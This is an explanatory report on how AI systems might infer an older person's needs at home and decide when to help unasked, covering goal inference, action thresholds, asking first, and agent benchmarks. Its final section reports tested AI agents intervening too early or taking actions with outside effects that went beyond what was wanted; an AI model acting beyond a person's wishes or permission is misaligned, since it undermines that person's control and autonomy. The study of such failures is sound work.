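# Whether AI systems understand context well enough to help older people unasked

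## What it takes to help an older person without being asked

Proactive assistance is help that a system starts on its own because it has inferred a need. For an older person at home, the system might be a voice assistant, a set of sensors, a pair of glasses with a camera or a robot, and the help might be a question, a hint, a fetched object or a phone call to a relative. *Automation as Caregiver* (2002), a collection of workshop papers on technology for elder care, includes one by Christopher Geib on the problems of recognising what an older person intends. Demand has grown since then. Most older people would rather stay in their own homes than move into an institution. *A Systematic Review of Unmet Needs of Older Adults in Home Settings* (Dolman, Kaliappan and colleagues, 2025) cites a United Nations forecast of 2.1 billion people aged 60 and above by 2050.

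An 81-year-old woman who lives alone might go into the kitchen at eight in the evening, open a cupboard and stop with one hand on the door. Someone watching from the doorway could not tell whether she had forgotten what she came for, was looking for her tablets, was choosing between two kinds of tea, was listening to the radio in the next room, or was waiting for a dizzy spell to pass.

A good human carer in that doorway would know that she takes her blood-pressure tablets at about eight and keeps them in that cupboard, that her memory has got worse since the spring, and that her son rang in the afternoon and upset her. The carer would also know that she hates being reminded and responds better to a question about tea than to one about tablets. Little of this is visible in the kitchen at eight o'clock. *We Are the Dirty Hands* (Green, Ruth and colleagues, 2026), which draws on workshops with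 24 professional carers, describes this side of the job, in which carers build trust, manage the family's expectations and respond to needs that no care plan lists.

The carer does several things at once that an engineer has to build separately:

1. Perceiving: registering that she is in the kitchen and that the cupboard is open.
2. Recognising the activity: she is searching, or making tea, or just standing there.
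3. Inferring the goal: working out what she came in for.
4. Predicting what follows: she will find the tablets herself in ten seconds, or she will go back to her chair without them.
5. Judging whether she wants help, which is a different matter from whether help would be useful.
6. Choosing the form and the moment: silence, a question, a hint or an instruction, now or in a minute.

Intent inference is the usual name for working out what a person is trying to do from their words, actions and surroundings. Situational understanding is the broader ability to know what is happening around a person, what it means for them and what is likely to happen next. A system can do one of these well and the other badly, so *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of camera glasses, treats inferring a need, timing an intervention and choosing what to offer as separate problems.

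Even a simple goal can be hard to infer. Wang and Hoey, in *Hierarchical Task Recognition and Planning in Smart Homes with Partial Observability*, imagine a woman with mild Alzheimer's disease who might be washing her hands, making tea or making coffee. When she turns on the tap, the program's estimates barely change, because all three tasks involve it. Each goal starts at a third, then hand-washing rises to 36 per cent and each of the drinks falls to 32 per cent. A carer who had just seen her come in from the garden would be much surer that she was washing her hands.

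Seeing a relevant object is not enough to tell an assistant that someone needs help. The woman's tablets are in the cupboard every time she opens it, including when she wants tea. *ProAgent* (2025), which describes an assistant that uses sensors in daily life, concludes that a relevant object should not trigger help without some cue that the person intends something. Sometimes that cue came hours earlier. *ProMemAgent* (2026) deals with intentions that people form early but can act on only later. Its agent receives video and sound from the wearer's position, phone notifications, a description of the wearer's habits and a record of earlier events, and at each moment it either responds or stays silent. If a pharmacist told the woman this morning to take a new tablet after dinner, that conversation explains why she pauses at the cupboard.

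Choosing the form of help takes skill. Yaddaden, Bier and colleagues (2026), in *When minimal assistance is not enough*, analysed videos of occupational therapists with 40 older adults, each of whom had $20 to prepare a meal for guests. The therapists tried to give just enough help. When one woman was about to leave the house without money, the therapist first asked whether she still had the $20. After she had searched her pockets, the therapist suggested that it might be in her purse. Hints of this kind made up 48 of the 126 instances of verbal help. For 13 of the 40 people, hints stopped being enough at some point, and the therapist gave the answer, told the person what to do, pointed out a danger or stepped in physically.

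### Why a timer does not count

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a proactive intervention. The system must introduce something that no instruction or preset rule already contained, such as the moment to speak or the aim of the help. It must have been able to stay silent. It must base its choice on beliefs about what the person wants, the current situation and what its action would lead to. Finally, it must aim at a benefit that the person would endorse or that the person and the system share. A speaker on the counter that announces "time for your tablets" every evening at eight fails this test because a rule fixed both the time and the words. It gives a scheduled prompt, which is a message or action that follows from a time or rule set in advance, with no inference about the person's present need.

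A scheduled reminder from a smart speaker can help an older woman take her tablets, even though the speaker understands nothing. A system can also read her situation correctly and fail to help because she doesn't want it to intervene. Whether a system helps is therefore only weak evidence of whether it understood, and vice versa.

A system that doesn't understand context can cause harm when someone's evening departs from their routine. Chan, Gharat and colleagues (2026) observe in *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* that preset rules can make a reminder fire too early, too late or not at all. If a woman takes her tablets at half past seven and forgets that she has, a reminder at eight could lead her to take a second dose.

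Some help falls between what a timer does and what a carer does. Chan and colleagues discuss the request "remind me to take the food out of the microwave if I forget". No single sensor detects forgetting, so the system has to infer it from a sequence in which the door opens, the power draw rises and falls, and then the door stays shut for a set time. The person has supplied the goal, and the system only works out when to remind her. It can still be wrong, since she may have left the food in there to keep warm.

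### Three levels of initiative

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, sort robot assistance by how much the robot has to find out for itself. At level 0 (reactive), the person's goal and way of reaching it are both known. They think this happens only in rigid settings, such as a production line with a fixed order of work. At level 1, the goal is known, but the robot has to learn how the person will reach it. If a woman is making tea, for example, the robot must find out whether she fills the kettle or fetches the cup first. Level 2 is unprompted assistance, where neither the goal nor the behaviour is known and the robot has only the present state of the home and a record of what has happened there before.

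The therapists in Yaddaden and colleagues' videos were working at something like level 1, while the kitchen at eight o'clock is a level 2 problem. The therapists had set the task themselves, so they knew what each person was supposed to be doing, but they still needed training and close attention to decide when to speak.

Patel and Chernova argue that only level 2 frees a person from the work of delegating. It is also where the robot's ignorance does the most harm. In their model, the value of a goal depends partly on a hidden state, which includes hunger, fatigue and the influence of other people. A cooked meal is worth more to someone who is hungry, but the robot cannot observe hunger directly. They score a robot by comparing the day with the robot to the same day without it, taking the change in the value of the goals achieved minus the change in effort (ΔV − ΔC). A robot that puts the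 cereal bowl where the person does not want it lowers this score, because the person has to find the bowl and move it.

The work at level 2 can be divided into grounding, anticipation and planning. Grounding turns a stream of observed actions into goals, anticipation predicts the person's next goals and steps, and planning picks an action. Grounding is harder than it sounds because someone has to decide what counts as a goal. "Pick up the apple" is too narrow to be of much use, and "have breakfast" may be too broad to determine which bowl to fetch.

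### The needs of later life and the traces they leave

Dolman and colleagues reviewed more than sixty articles on the unmet needs of older people living at home. They found needs in six areas: managing health, social life, practical matters such as help in the home, information, technology, and access to healthcare. Practical needs came up most often, in 25 articles, but social needs were slightly more common among the 40 articles that assessed needs first-hand. An AI assistant can't meet some of these needs, such as affordable housing. Among those it might notice, some are much easier to see than others.

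Sensors can only partly detect whether an older person has taken medication or eaten. A contact sensor can detect that a pillbox or fridge was opened, and a smart plug can detect that the microwave ran, but neither can confirm that the person swallowed the tablet or ate the soup. Drinking too little is even harder to detect, because the evidence is something that didn't happen, such as filling a glass.

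Falls leave clearer signs. Floor and motion sensors can detect changes in gait and movement associated with a higher risk of falling, as Green and colleagues note in their account of earlier work. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, more than one in four people aged 65 and older fall each year, and fewer than half of them tell their doctor. A machine could therefore detect a need that the person has chosen not to mention, which is a reason both to want such a machine and to object to it.

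Wearable devices and home sensors can track vital signs, activity and sleep, so some illnesses will show up as changes from a person's usual pattern. Pain and low mood are much less visible in this data. Someone in pain may sit still for longer, but people also do that when it rains.

A camera can show that someone is looking for a lost object, but usually not where the object is. One of the people in Yaddaden and colleagues' videos opened drawer after drawer before finding what she wanted, and a system with a camera could have recognised that she was searching. To tell her where to look, it would need to have recorded where she put the object down, so the camera would have to be running most of the time.

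Scams are unusual in that much of the evidence is already digital. Scammers typically make contact by text message or through social media, according to HousingWire's summary of the FBI's figures for 2025. Americans aged 60 and older filed 201,266 complaints of internet crime that year, with an average loss of $38,500. AARP, the American association for older people, reports from the same data that their losses came to $7.7 billion, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their thirties and forties. A system that reads an older person's messages could detect a fraud as it begins, but it would also intrude on that person's privacy.

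A system can count an older person's visitors and phone calls, but those counts aren't enough to tell whether the person is lonely. Dolman and colleagues found that dissatisfaction with the quality of contact contributes to loneliness, as does lack of contact, and that unpleasant dealings with family and friends make it worse. A system that only counts contact would record an unpleasant call from a son as company.

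### How ageing changes the problem

Poor sight and hearing make every step of helping an older person less certain. If she doesn't answer a prompt spoken from the next room, the system has to work out why. She may not have heard it, she may be ignoring it, or she may have fallen.

Memory impairment is a bigger problem because it undermines the assumption that people's actions reveal their goals. Wang and Hoey point out that people with cognitive impairments often repeat steps or do them in the wrong order. Yaddaden and colleagues describe a man with mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves a person largely independent. He had talked about going to the grocery shop, then turned to a Sudoku, and when the therapist prompted him he asked, "Is it over?" A system that correctly inferred his current goal would have identified the Sudoku, but he needed help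 with the shopping trip he had forgotten.

Small hesitations in everyday tasks carry some information about a person's cognition. For *Subtle Inefficiencies in Everyday Tasks are Significantly More Frequent*, Mckniff, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) had 89 people over 65 do a breakfast task and a lunch task on two occasions, and counted inefficient reaches, touches and extra movements. The 15 with mild cognitive impairment made significantly more of them than the 74 without. But the link with memory scores was weak (a correlation of about −0.22), and a person's count on the first occasion predicted the second only moderately. A single pause at a cupboard is therefore very weak evidence about someone's memory, though many pauses over some months might be stronger evidence.

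Routines also change. Patel and Chernova list adaptation to changing needs among the themes that run through the whole problem, and Tang and colleagues warn that a system's long-term memory may retain goals the person has dropped. In old age, a change in routine can be a symptom of decline. If the woman starts coming into the kitchen at ten instead of eight, she may be going to bed later, or she may be losing track of time. A system will treat decline as normal if it adapts quickly, but if it adapts slowly it will keep reminding her about a habit she has given up.

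The help people need also varies in ways that a diagnosis does not fully explain. Of the 21 people in Yaddaden and colleagues' study who had no diagnosis, 11 made at least one critical error, meaning one that could end the task or put someone at risk, and six needed more than hints. Dolman and colleagues reach a similar view from the literature on needs and call for personalised help rather than one design for everyone.

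### The models, and the two ways to be wrong

Earlier assistants could recognise only what their makers had written down. Wang and Hoey's program had three goals and 18 simulated sensors, and they spelled out every step of every task. Much of the recent optimism is based on language models, AI models that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, reason and operate software. Chan and colleagues use one to turn an everyday request for a reminder into a short piece of code. A vision-language model also takes images or video as input, so it can work from a picture of the woman at the cupboard as well as a description.

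Such models come with general knowledge that nobody had to enter by hand, for example that people keep tablets in kitchen cupboards and that someone who stops in the middle of a movement may be confused. Details about this woman, such as when she takes her tablets, the call from her son and her dislike of reminders, must come from sensors, records or conversation. Without these details, the model can only infer what an average old woman would need.

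Any system that offers unasked help can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an intervention when no help was needed, such as asking a woman about her tablets while she is choosing her tea. A missed need is a failure to intervene when help was needed, such as staying silent when she shuts the cupboard and goes back to her chair without her tablets. The harm varies with the situation. One unwanted reminder is a minor annoyance, but thirty in a month may lead her to unplug the speaker, and if the system stays silent during a scam, she may lose her savings. The action threshold, which is how probable a need must be before acting on it is better than waiting, has to reflect these harms.

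False alarms are also much easier for a system to learn from than missed chances to help, because an older woman can complain about a reminder she did not want. Tang and colleagues point out that a system that stays silent cannot observe whether help was needed. If the woman has forgotten her tablets, she can't easily report that she needed a reminder.

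## How a system guesses a person's goal and decides whether to act

A system can't apply an action threshold until it has a probability to compare with it. The standard way to get one is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. The system starts with a list of things the person might be trying to do and gives each a starting probability, called the prior. When the person does something, the system multiplies each prior by a likelihood, which is how probable that action would be if the person really had that goal. It then divides each product by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to one:

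P(goal | action) = P(goal) × P(action | goal) ÷ (the sum of these products over all the goals)

The answer serves as the prior when the person does the next thing.

### The kitchen at eight o'clock, in numbers

Suppose the system has three explanations for why the 81-year-old woman has come into the kitchen: she wants her tablets, she wants tea, or she wants to check the stove. She opens the cupboard and then fills the kettle. The numbers used in this example throughout the section are illustrative, not measured.

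| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of opening the cupboard | Probability after the cupboard | Likelihood of filling the kettle | Probability after the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Tea | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| Stove | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

For the cupboard, the products are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.005. Dividing each by their sum, 0.505, gives probabilities of about 0.59 for tablets, 0.40 for tea and 0.01 for the stove. Opening the cupboard nearly rules out the stove but hardly separates tablets from tea, because she keeps both in there. Someone who wants tea is nine times as likely to fill the kettle as someone who came for tablets, so when she fills it, the probability of tablets falls to about 0.14.

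Many research programs calculate the likelihood of each action under each goal with a planner, which finds the most efficient route to the goal and gives a higher probability to actions on or near it. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), for example, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(−β × length), where length is the estimated length of the shortest route to the goal that starts with that action. A large β means the person almost always takes the best next step, and a β of zero means they act at random. Researchers call this approach inverse planning because it works backwards from behaviour to the goal that would explain it.

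### When actions stop serving goals

Inverse planning assumes that a person's actions serve their goals, apart from some noise. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) states that the usual formula covers only non-systematic deviations, such as an occasional slip of the hand. Memory impairment causes systematic ones. For example, a woman who comes in for her tablets may see the kettle and fill it out of habit, and she may do this most evenings.

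We can allow for this by raising the likelihood that she fills the kettle when she has come for her tablets. If she often drifts to the kettle at such times, that likelihood might be 0.4 instead of 0.1. The products are then 0.12 for tablets, 0.18 for tea and 0.0005 for the stove, and the probability of tablets rises from 0.14 to about 0.40. Lowering β would instead make every irrelevant action more likely, including opening the oven, whereas she drifts towards the kettle in particular.

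People allow for mistakes when they guess someone's goal, without being told to. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed volunteers animations of a figure trying to collect one of three gems in a maze with locked doors. In one animation, the figure uses its only key on the first door on the way to the red gem and then gets stuck at the second. The 18 volunteers included in the analysis recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see it would never get there. At that point, the standard near-rational model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, the only gem the figure could reach without a key. A model that allowed for short-sighted plans and slips matched people's judgements much better, with a correlation of 0.87 across 16 animations. It builds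 on a method that Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, developed for inferring goals from failed attempts and backtracking.

The figure in the maze made the mistakes of a healthy person in a hurry, whereas *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws on clinical research into the patterns of everyday errors made by people with dementia, strokes and brain injuries. They may skip a step because the goal behind it has faded, or do something else because they fail to suppress a competing action. The researchers generated 20,000 household episodes, 12,000 of them with errors, at rates matched to the clinical studies. Omissions were the most common kind of error (5,346 of 12,746), and they make it hard for a system to help early. Because the order of steps can vary, a person who hasn't yet taken her tablets may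 still do so, and a monitor can confirm the omission only when she declares the task finished.

On 60 of these episodes, the larger language models, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, raised their first alarm at the right moment in 42 to 50 per cent of the episodes that contained errors, but they also raised an alarm in 30 to 77 per cent of the episodes without errors. For human annotators, the figures were 73 and 17 per cent. The models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models have come out since, and 60 episodes is a small sample. But the test was easier than helping in a real kitchen, because the models knew which task the person was doing and received a clean list of actions instead of a video. The correct episodes also lacked the harmless extra actions of real people, which would probably have set off more false alarms.

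The woman may also have changed her mind. Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, treated this as a separate problem and gave a probabilistic method for detecting that someone has dropped a goal. To an assistant in the home, dropping a goal and forgetting it can look identical. Reminding someone to take her tablets helps if she has forgotten them but irritates her if she has decided to take them at bedtime.

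### From a probability to a decision

Let p be the probability that she needs a reminder. Let B be the benefit of reminding her if she does, and C the cost of reminding her if she doesn't, both measured against staying silent. The expected gain from speaking is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

The expected value of speaking is above zero when p is greater than the action threshold, C/(B + C), which is 0.2 when B = 4 and C = 1. The model without drift puts the probability of tablets at 0.14, so the system stays silent (speaking would have an expected value of about −0.3). The model with drift puts it at 0.40, so the system reminds her (about +1.0). The two systems have the same sensors and the same values for B and C, and differ only in one assumption about how she behaves when her memory slips.

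Horvitz (1999) derived this threshold in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the emails a person opened and estimated whether that person wanted to schedule a meeting. Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a healthy person. Replacing H with C and simplifying gives C/(B + C).

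The kitchen example simplifies by treating the probability that she came for her tablets as the probability that she needs a reminder. She may remember the tablets and be filling the kettle so that she has something to swallow them with. If that were true half the times she came for them, the probability that she needs a reminder would drop from 0.40 to 0.20, right at the threshold. So a system can infer the goal correctly and still have no good reason to speak.

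*PRISM* (2026) describes a design for a proactive agent that estimates both the probability that someone needs help and the probability that they would accept an offer of it. The agent intervenes only if acceptance is likely enough, and this threshold is lower when the agent is more certain of the need. For a woman who hates being reminded, this seems better than a design that uses a single probability.

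### How the threshold moves

The threshold depends on the action and on the moment. These values are again illustrative:

| Action | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency call after an apparent fall | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Spoken reminder about tablets | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| The same reminder while she is on the phone | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| The same reminder when she may already have taken them | 4 | 6 | 0.60 |
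| Robot moves her cup to where it expects her to want it | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

An emergency call has a low threshold because hours on the floor can kill, while a mistaken call mostly wastes someone's time. Mistaken calls may still be common, since real emergencies are rare. Moving an object has a high threshold because a right guess saves her only a few steps, while a wrong one leaves her searching for the cup, which is hard for someone with a poor memory. Even for a spoken reminder, the risk of a second dose would be enough to stop the model with drift from giving one at 0.40.

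Horvitz made the same point about office workers. The threshold for acting is higher when someone is concentrating, because an unwanted interruption is more disruptive, and lower when they are in a hurry, because a missed need does more harm. In tests with several users, people wanted more time to read longer emails before the program offered help.

Someone also has to choose B and C. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes scenarios that omit one of the two costs. In one, a student may drop out, and the model is given the cost of failing to step in (1,000) but not the cost of an unnecessary intervention. The correct response is to give a probability, point out the missing cost and make no decision. An assistant in a kitchen can't avoid the decision this way, because making no decision means staying silent. In practice, a designer will set the costs for thousands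 of homes at once unless each person can change them. LookOut let its users set the thresholds themselves.

The simple formula leaves out the chance to observe more and step in later, which Tang and colleagues count as part of the value of staying silent. This matters a great deal at eight o'clock because if the system waits a minute, she will probably either take the tablets or walk out without them, and a reminder will work nearly as well then as now. After a fall, waiting a minute does more harm and may reveal little.

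A system that helps by joining in a task can also wait too long. *MindZero* (2026) tests a helper that watches someone assemble coloured blocks and has to work out which two the person wants. If the helper infers the goal late, there is little left to help with, but if it commits early to a wrong guess, it works towards the wrong goal and then has to change course, which can waste more effort than the help would have saved.

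### What language models add and what they leave out

Classical goal inference needs someone to label past actions with the goals behind them, as Patel and Chernova point out, and it can only infer goals that are on its list. If the woman has come in for a torch because a bulb has gone, a system whose list contains only tablets, tea and the stove will split the probability among those three, however strangely she behaves. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* avoids this limit by generating candidate goals from what the person has just done and then filtering them using Bayes' rule.

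A language model is well suited to suggesting possible explanations from a description of the scene, such as the torch, the dizzy spell or an expected visitor. It can also use its general knowledge to estimate roughly how likely each one is.

*Satori* (Li, Turakhia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for an augmented-reality headset, which overlays guidance on what the wearer sees. The system combines vision models with a language model to estimate what the wearer believes (including where things are), what they are trying to achieve and what the next step will be. In a study of 16 people doing four everyday tasks, its guidance did about as well as guidance that professional designers had prepared for each task, though the study was too small to rule out a real difference. The system did not need rules written for each task.

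The prior of 0.5 for tablets came from this woman's own routine, which a language model has no information about. For an average older woman walking into a kitchen at eight, the prior might be 0.1 for tablets and 0.8 for tea. With those numbers, the model with drift gives a probability of about 0.06 for tablets after the kettle, so the system stays silent on an evening when she needs it. Raising the prior again would require a record of her habits, probably weeks long.

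Some of the knowledge an assistant lacks is in earlier conversations. *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults* (London, Razin and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical patient, Ann, whose doctor has urged her over several visits to see a dietitian. When the doctor raises it again, Ann replies, "what do I have to lose?" The doctor takes this as a promise to go, but an assistant that missed the earlier visits would treat it as a vague question and leave the dietitian out of her diary. A current language model might well guess that Ann was agreeing to something, but it could not know what without a record of those visits.

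The system's probabilities are another weakness. A system is well calibrated if the needs it rates as 30 per cent likely turn out to be real about 30 per cent of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that the models tested were, on average, more confident than accurate. They were underconfident on the easiest tasks and more overconfident on hard ones, which presumably include guessing why someone has stopped at a cupboard.

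Suppose the true probability of a need is 0.14 and an overconfident system estimates it at 0.30. The system will speak because its estimate is above the threshold of 0.2. Over 100 such evenings, it will help on 14 and interrupt unnecessarily on 86, for a total of 14 × 4 − 86 × 1 = −30.

Reasoning makes a large difference when a model has to update a belief step by step. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models without reasoning drifted far from the correct probabilities after a few pieces of evidence, and relying on their estimates cut the final success rate by at least 30 per cent compared with exact updating. Switching on reasoning closed much of the gap in all three models that had it, but it also made them slow, because they typically kept rechecking a correct answer for thousands of words. *BayesBench* (2026) found that current models are capable of Bayesian updating, but whether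 they do it depends heavily on the circumstances.

Ordinary software could do the arithmetic instead. *NIPE* takes a formal description of the scene and computes the probabilities exactly. But the accuracy of the result still depends on the likelihoods. For the woman at the kettle, exact arithmetic gives 0.14 or 0.40, depending on whether the likelihoods account for the fact that she drifts.

### Asking first

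The system could also ask, "Were you looking for something?" Horvitz added this third option to the calculation and got two thresholds. The system stays silent below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes an equivalent in medicine, where a doctor withholds treatment at low probabilities, orders a test at intermediate ones, and treats without a test at high ones.

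Suppose a question scores 3 if she needs her tablets (less than a direct reminder, because it takes longer and she has to answer) and −0.4 if she doesn't. Asking is then better than silence when the probability that she needs them is above about 0.12, and reminding is better than asking above about 0.38. The model with drift, at 0.40, still leads to a reminder, though only just. Because the penalty for an unneeded question is small, the model without drift, at 0.14, now leads to a question, so a system with this worse model of her memory can still find out that she needs her tablets.

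Even a perfect answer to a question has limited value. At a probability of 0.40, it would save her a pointless reminder 60 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.6. At 0.14, where the system would otherwise say nothing, the answer would reveal a real need 14 per cent of the time at a value of 4, which is again about 0.6. A question that bothers her more than that isn't worth asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models human conversation using the same quantity, the expected loss from acting without full information, so uncertainty matters most when mistakes are serious.

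If a question annoys her as much as a reminder would, the reminder is better in this example however likely she is to need it, because it annoys her no more when she doesn't need it and helps her more when she does. Tang and colleagues add that a question has no value as information if no answer would change what the system does next. For example, if a pan is on fire, the assistant should not ask whether she meant to leave it on.

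Asking can also be wasteful when mistakes are easy to undo. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that estimates how much an answer would improve its help and weighs that against the burden of asking. When the user could easily correct it afterwards, the assistant found that asking was not always efficient. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt like this, and they asked fewer questions as they put more effort into reasoning. A stronger model therefore won't necessarily be better at deciding when to ask.

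People seem to appreciate good questions when they have asked for something. In the user study in *Is That Clear?* (2026), people whose assistant asked clarifying questions were somewhat more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 on average) and felt less need to double-check its answers (5.1 against 5.7). Their trust in it did not differ significantly. But those people had started the conversation themselves, while an unprompted question would first of all interrupt the woman in the kitchen.

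Memory impairment also weakens the case for asking. Someone who has forgotten why they came into the room may honestly answer that they are making tea, and the system will conclude that they need nothing. More broadly, London and colleagues write that an assistant that constantly checks its understanding can take up more of a person's attention than it saves, and that the people who most need an assistant may be the least able to supervise it. A carefully worded question can partly avoid this. When the occupational therapist in Yaddaden and colleagues' study asked a woman whether she still had her $20, the question worked as a reminder whatever she answered.

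### Doing it herself

A more basic objection is that a person may have a goal that takes effort to reach and still not need help with it. She may want to make the tea herself. If a robot makes it for her, it achieves the goal it inferred but takes away the part of the evening she cared about. London and colleagues hold that a system assists someone only if it helps with the projects and activities that person finds meaningful, and note that handing tasks over can weaken a person's skills and sense of agency.

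One reply is that the calculation can include this as a cost. Patel and Chernova allow the cost of a person's action to depend on preference and enjoyment as well as effort. If making tea takes effort worth 2 but gives her enjoyment worth 3, a robot that makes it for her has a benefit of −1, so stepping in isn't justified even if the robot is certain she wants tea. The weights can also reflect her own views. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a patient's own view of how bad a treatment's harms are in the medical threshold. Likewise, if she minds interruptions twice as much as the designer assumed, C rises from 1 to 2 and the threshold for a reminder rises from 0.20 to 0.33.

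This reply is reasonable, but it needs numbers that hardly anyone has. Patel and Chernova acknowledge that such burdens are personal, change with the situation and are hard to quantify. She may enjoy making tea on a good day and find it exhausting on a bad one. A calculation for a single evening also misses harm that builds up slowly. If a robot makes her one cup of tea, it does her almost no harm, but after a year of this she may have lost the habit of making it herself. Tang and colleagues include a term for long-term benefits that the person endorses. This slow harm belongs in that term, but someone still has to estimate it.

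If the system treats every reason not to act as a penalty, a large enough benefit can outweigh any of them. If she has told the system never to ring her son, even a very high penalty for ringing him would still permit the call on some evenings. Tang and colleagues therefore treat permission as a hard limit and remove unauthorised actions before the comparison starts. They also don't let the system infer permission from behaviour, so her not complaining last time doesn't count as consent.

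Help can change what people want, and this is the hardest case for the cost approach. London and colleagues warn that someone who relies on an assistant may drift towards the activities it supports well and give up others that mattered more. A system that learned that person's preferences from their behaviour would then record the new activities as preferred and count the change as a success.

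## Tests of when AI agents step in, using messages, calendars and files

Testing whether an AI model times its help well is easier on a phone or computer than in a kitchen. Messages, appointments and payments are already text, so the model can't misread a camera image, and researchers can give many models the same evidence. In 2026, several groups built such tests for agents, which are language models that operate software.

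### How such a test works

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 fictional people, five for each of ten areas of life, such as health, family and the household. Each person has email, a calendar, chat, contacts, a wallet, a small database and some text files. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote eight scenarios for each person, 400 in all. Two human reviewers checked every scenario, and 111 needed revision.

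Each scenario concerns a single need, which may be something missing for a future plan, a stalled activity, a possible harm, or an optional benefit. It unfolds over four to six events, such as an incoming message or a new calendar entry, and nobody asks for help. The agent has to look up at least one fact in the database or the files to respond well. The scenario must also include a point when help would be too early and a later point when it would be too late.

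Suppose someone wrote a scenario to these rules for the 81-year-old woman:

1. On Monday, the hospital emails her to confirm an eye appointment at ten on Thursday and warns that the drops will blur her sight.
2. On Tuesday, her son writes in the family chat that he can probably drive her.
3. At noon on Wednesday, he writes that he has to work after all.
4. At half past nine on Thursday, her calendar shows a reminder.

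One of her text files has the number of a volunteer driver service, which takes bookings until four o'clock the day before a trip. The file also has a note that she likes to arrange her own lifts.

The agent sees the events up to one of these points. It can search the apps and files any number of times, and then it must either issue one command or do nothing. On Monday and Tuesday it should do nothing, because her son will probably drive her. On Wednesday it should tell her about the driver service, with the number and the deadline. It should do more than remind her of the appointment, but it should not book the driver for her. By Thursday morning, she can no longer book the driver.

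Pei and colleagues sort responses into four action levels, which don't rank how good the responses are. At level 0 the agent only observes or looks things up. At level 1 it draws the person's attention to something. At level 2 it prepares something, such as a draft message, without committing anyone. At level 3 it carries out an action with outside effects, such as sending the message or making a payment.

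Ten models each responded twice to 400 scenarios. Twenty annotators divided up the 8,000 responses and judged whether each was useful, grounded in the evidence, well timed and in proportion. One annotator judged all the responses to a given scenario, which makes the comparison between models fairer but means that each verdict is one person's opinion.

### Too early and too much

The table gives the main results as percentages of each model's responses, with the average number of rounds of searching in the last column.

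| Model | Acceptable | Did not intervene | Too early | Too much | Search rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 30 | 11 | 7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70 | 32 | 11 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 65 | 4 | 21 | 15 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 3 | 24 | 16 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 4 | 28 | 19 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 55 | 0.4 | 25 | 20 | 1.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 54 | 5 | 24 | 18 | 1.8 |
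| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 3 | 26 | 15 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 42 | 21 | 23 | 12 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 30 | 5 | 28 | 17 | 0.4 |

The best model tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, responded acceptably in 72.88 per cent of cases. Its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is too small to be good evidence that it is better, given only 800 responses from each model. Stronger models have come out since.

Annotators rejected 3,575 responses, and 61.20 per cent of those were premature, excessive or both. Help came too early almost three times as often as it came too late. In about 3 per cent of all responses, the agent did nothing when help was due.

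These proportions depend partly on the test's design. Pei and colleagues spread the chosen moments across each scenario, so many fell before help was due. They note that the test doesn't estimate how often each error occurs in everyday life. But an ordinary day probably has many more moments when no help is needed, and seven of the ten models intervened at least 95 per cent of the time.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash were both tested on the same 623 moments. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often, gaining 6 points in acceptable interventions but losing 21 points in acceptable silence. It may be over-eager because its threshold for acting is too low or because it overestimates how likely a need is. HALO can't distinguish between these explanations because the agents don't report probabilities.

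Agents need to hold back in the right cases, not just more often. Qwen 3.5 9B held back in 21 per cent of cases, about as often as a person might want, but it should have stepped in for nearly half of those. The larger and newer Qwen 3.8 27B almost never held back, yet it did better on the moments common to both models.

Averaged over all ten models, 53.25 per cent of responses were acceptable in health and 55.00 per cent in family and caregiving, close to the overall figure of 55 per cent. In health, help that came too early was still the most common fault, but help that came too late or did too little was more common than in any other area, and excessive help was the least common. The models took level 3 actions in 6 per cent of health responses, against 21 per cent in family matters. They may be more cautious about health, which would reduce some harms and increase others.

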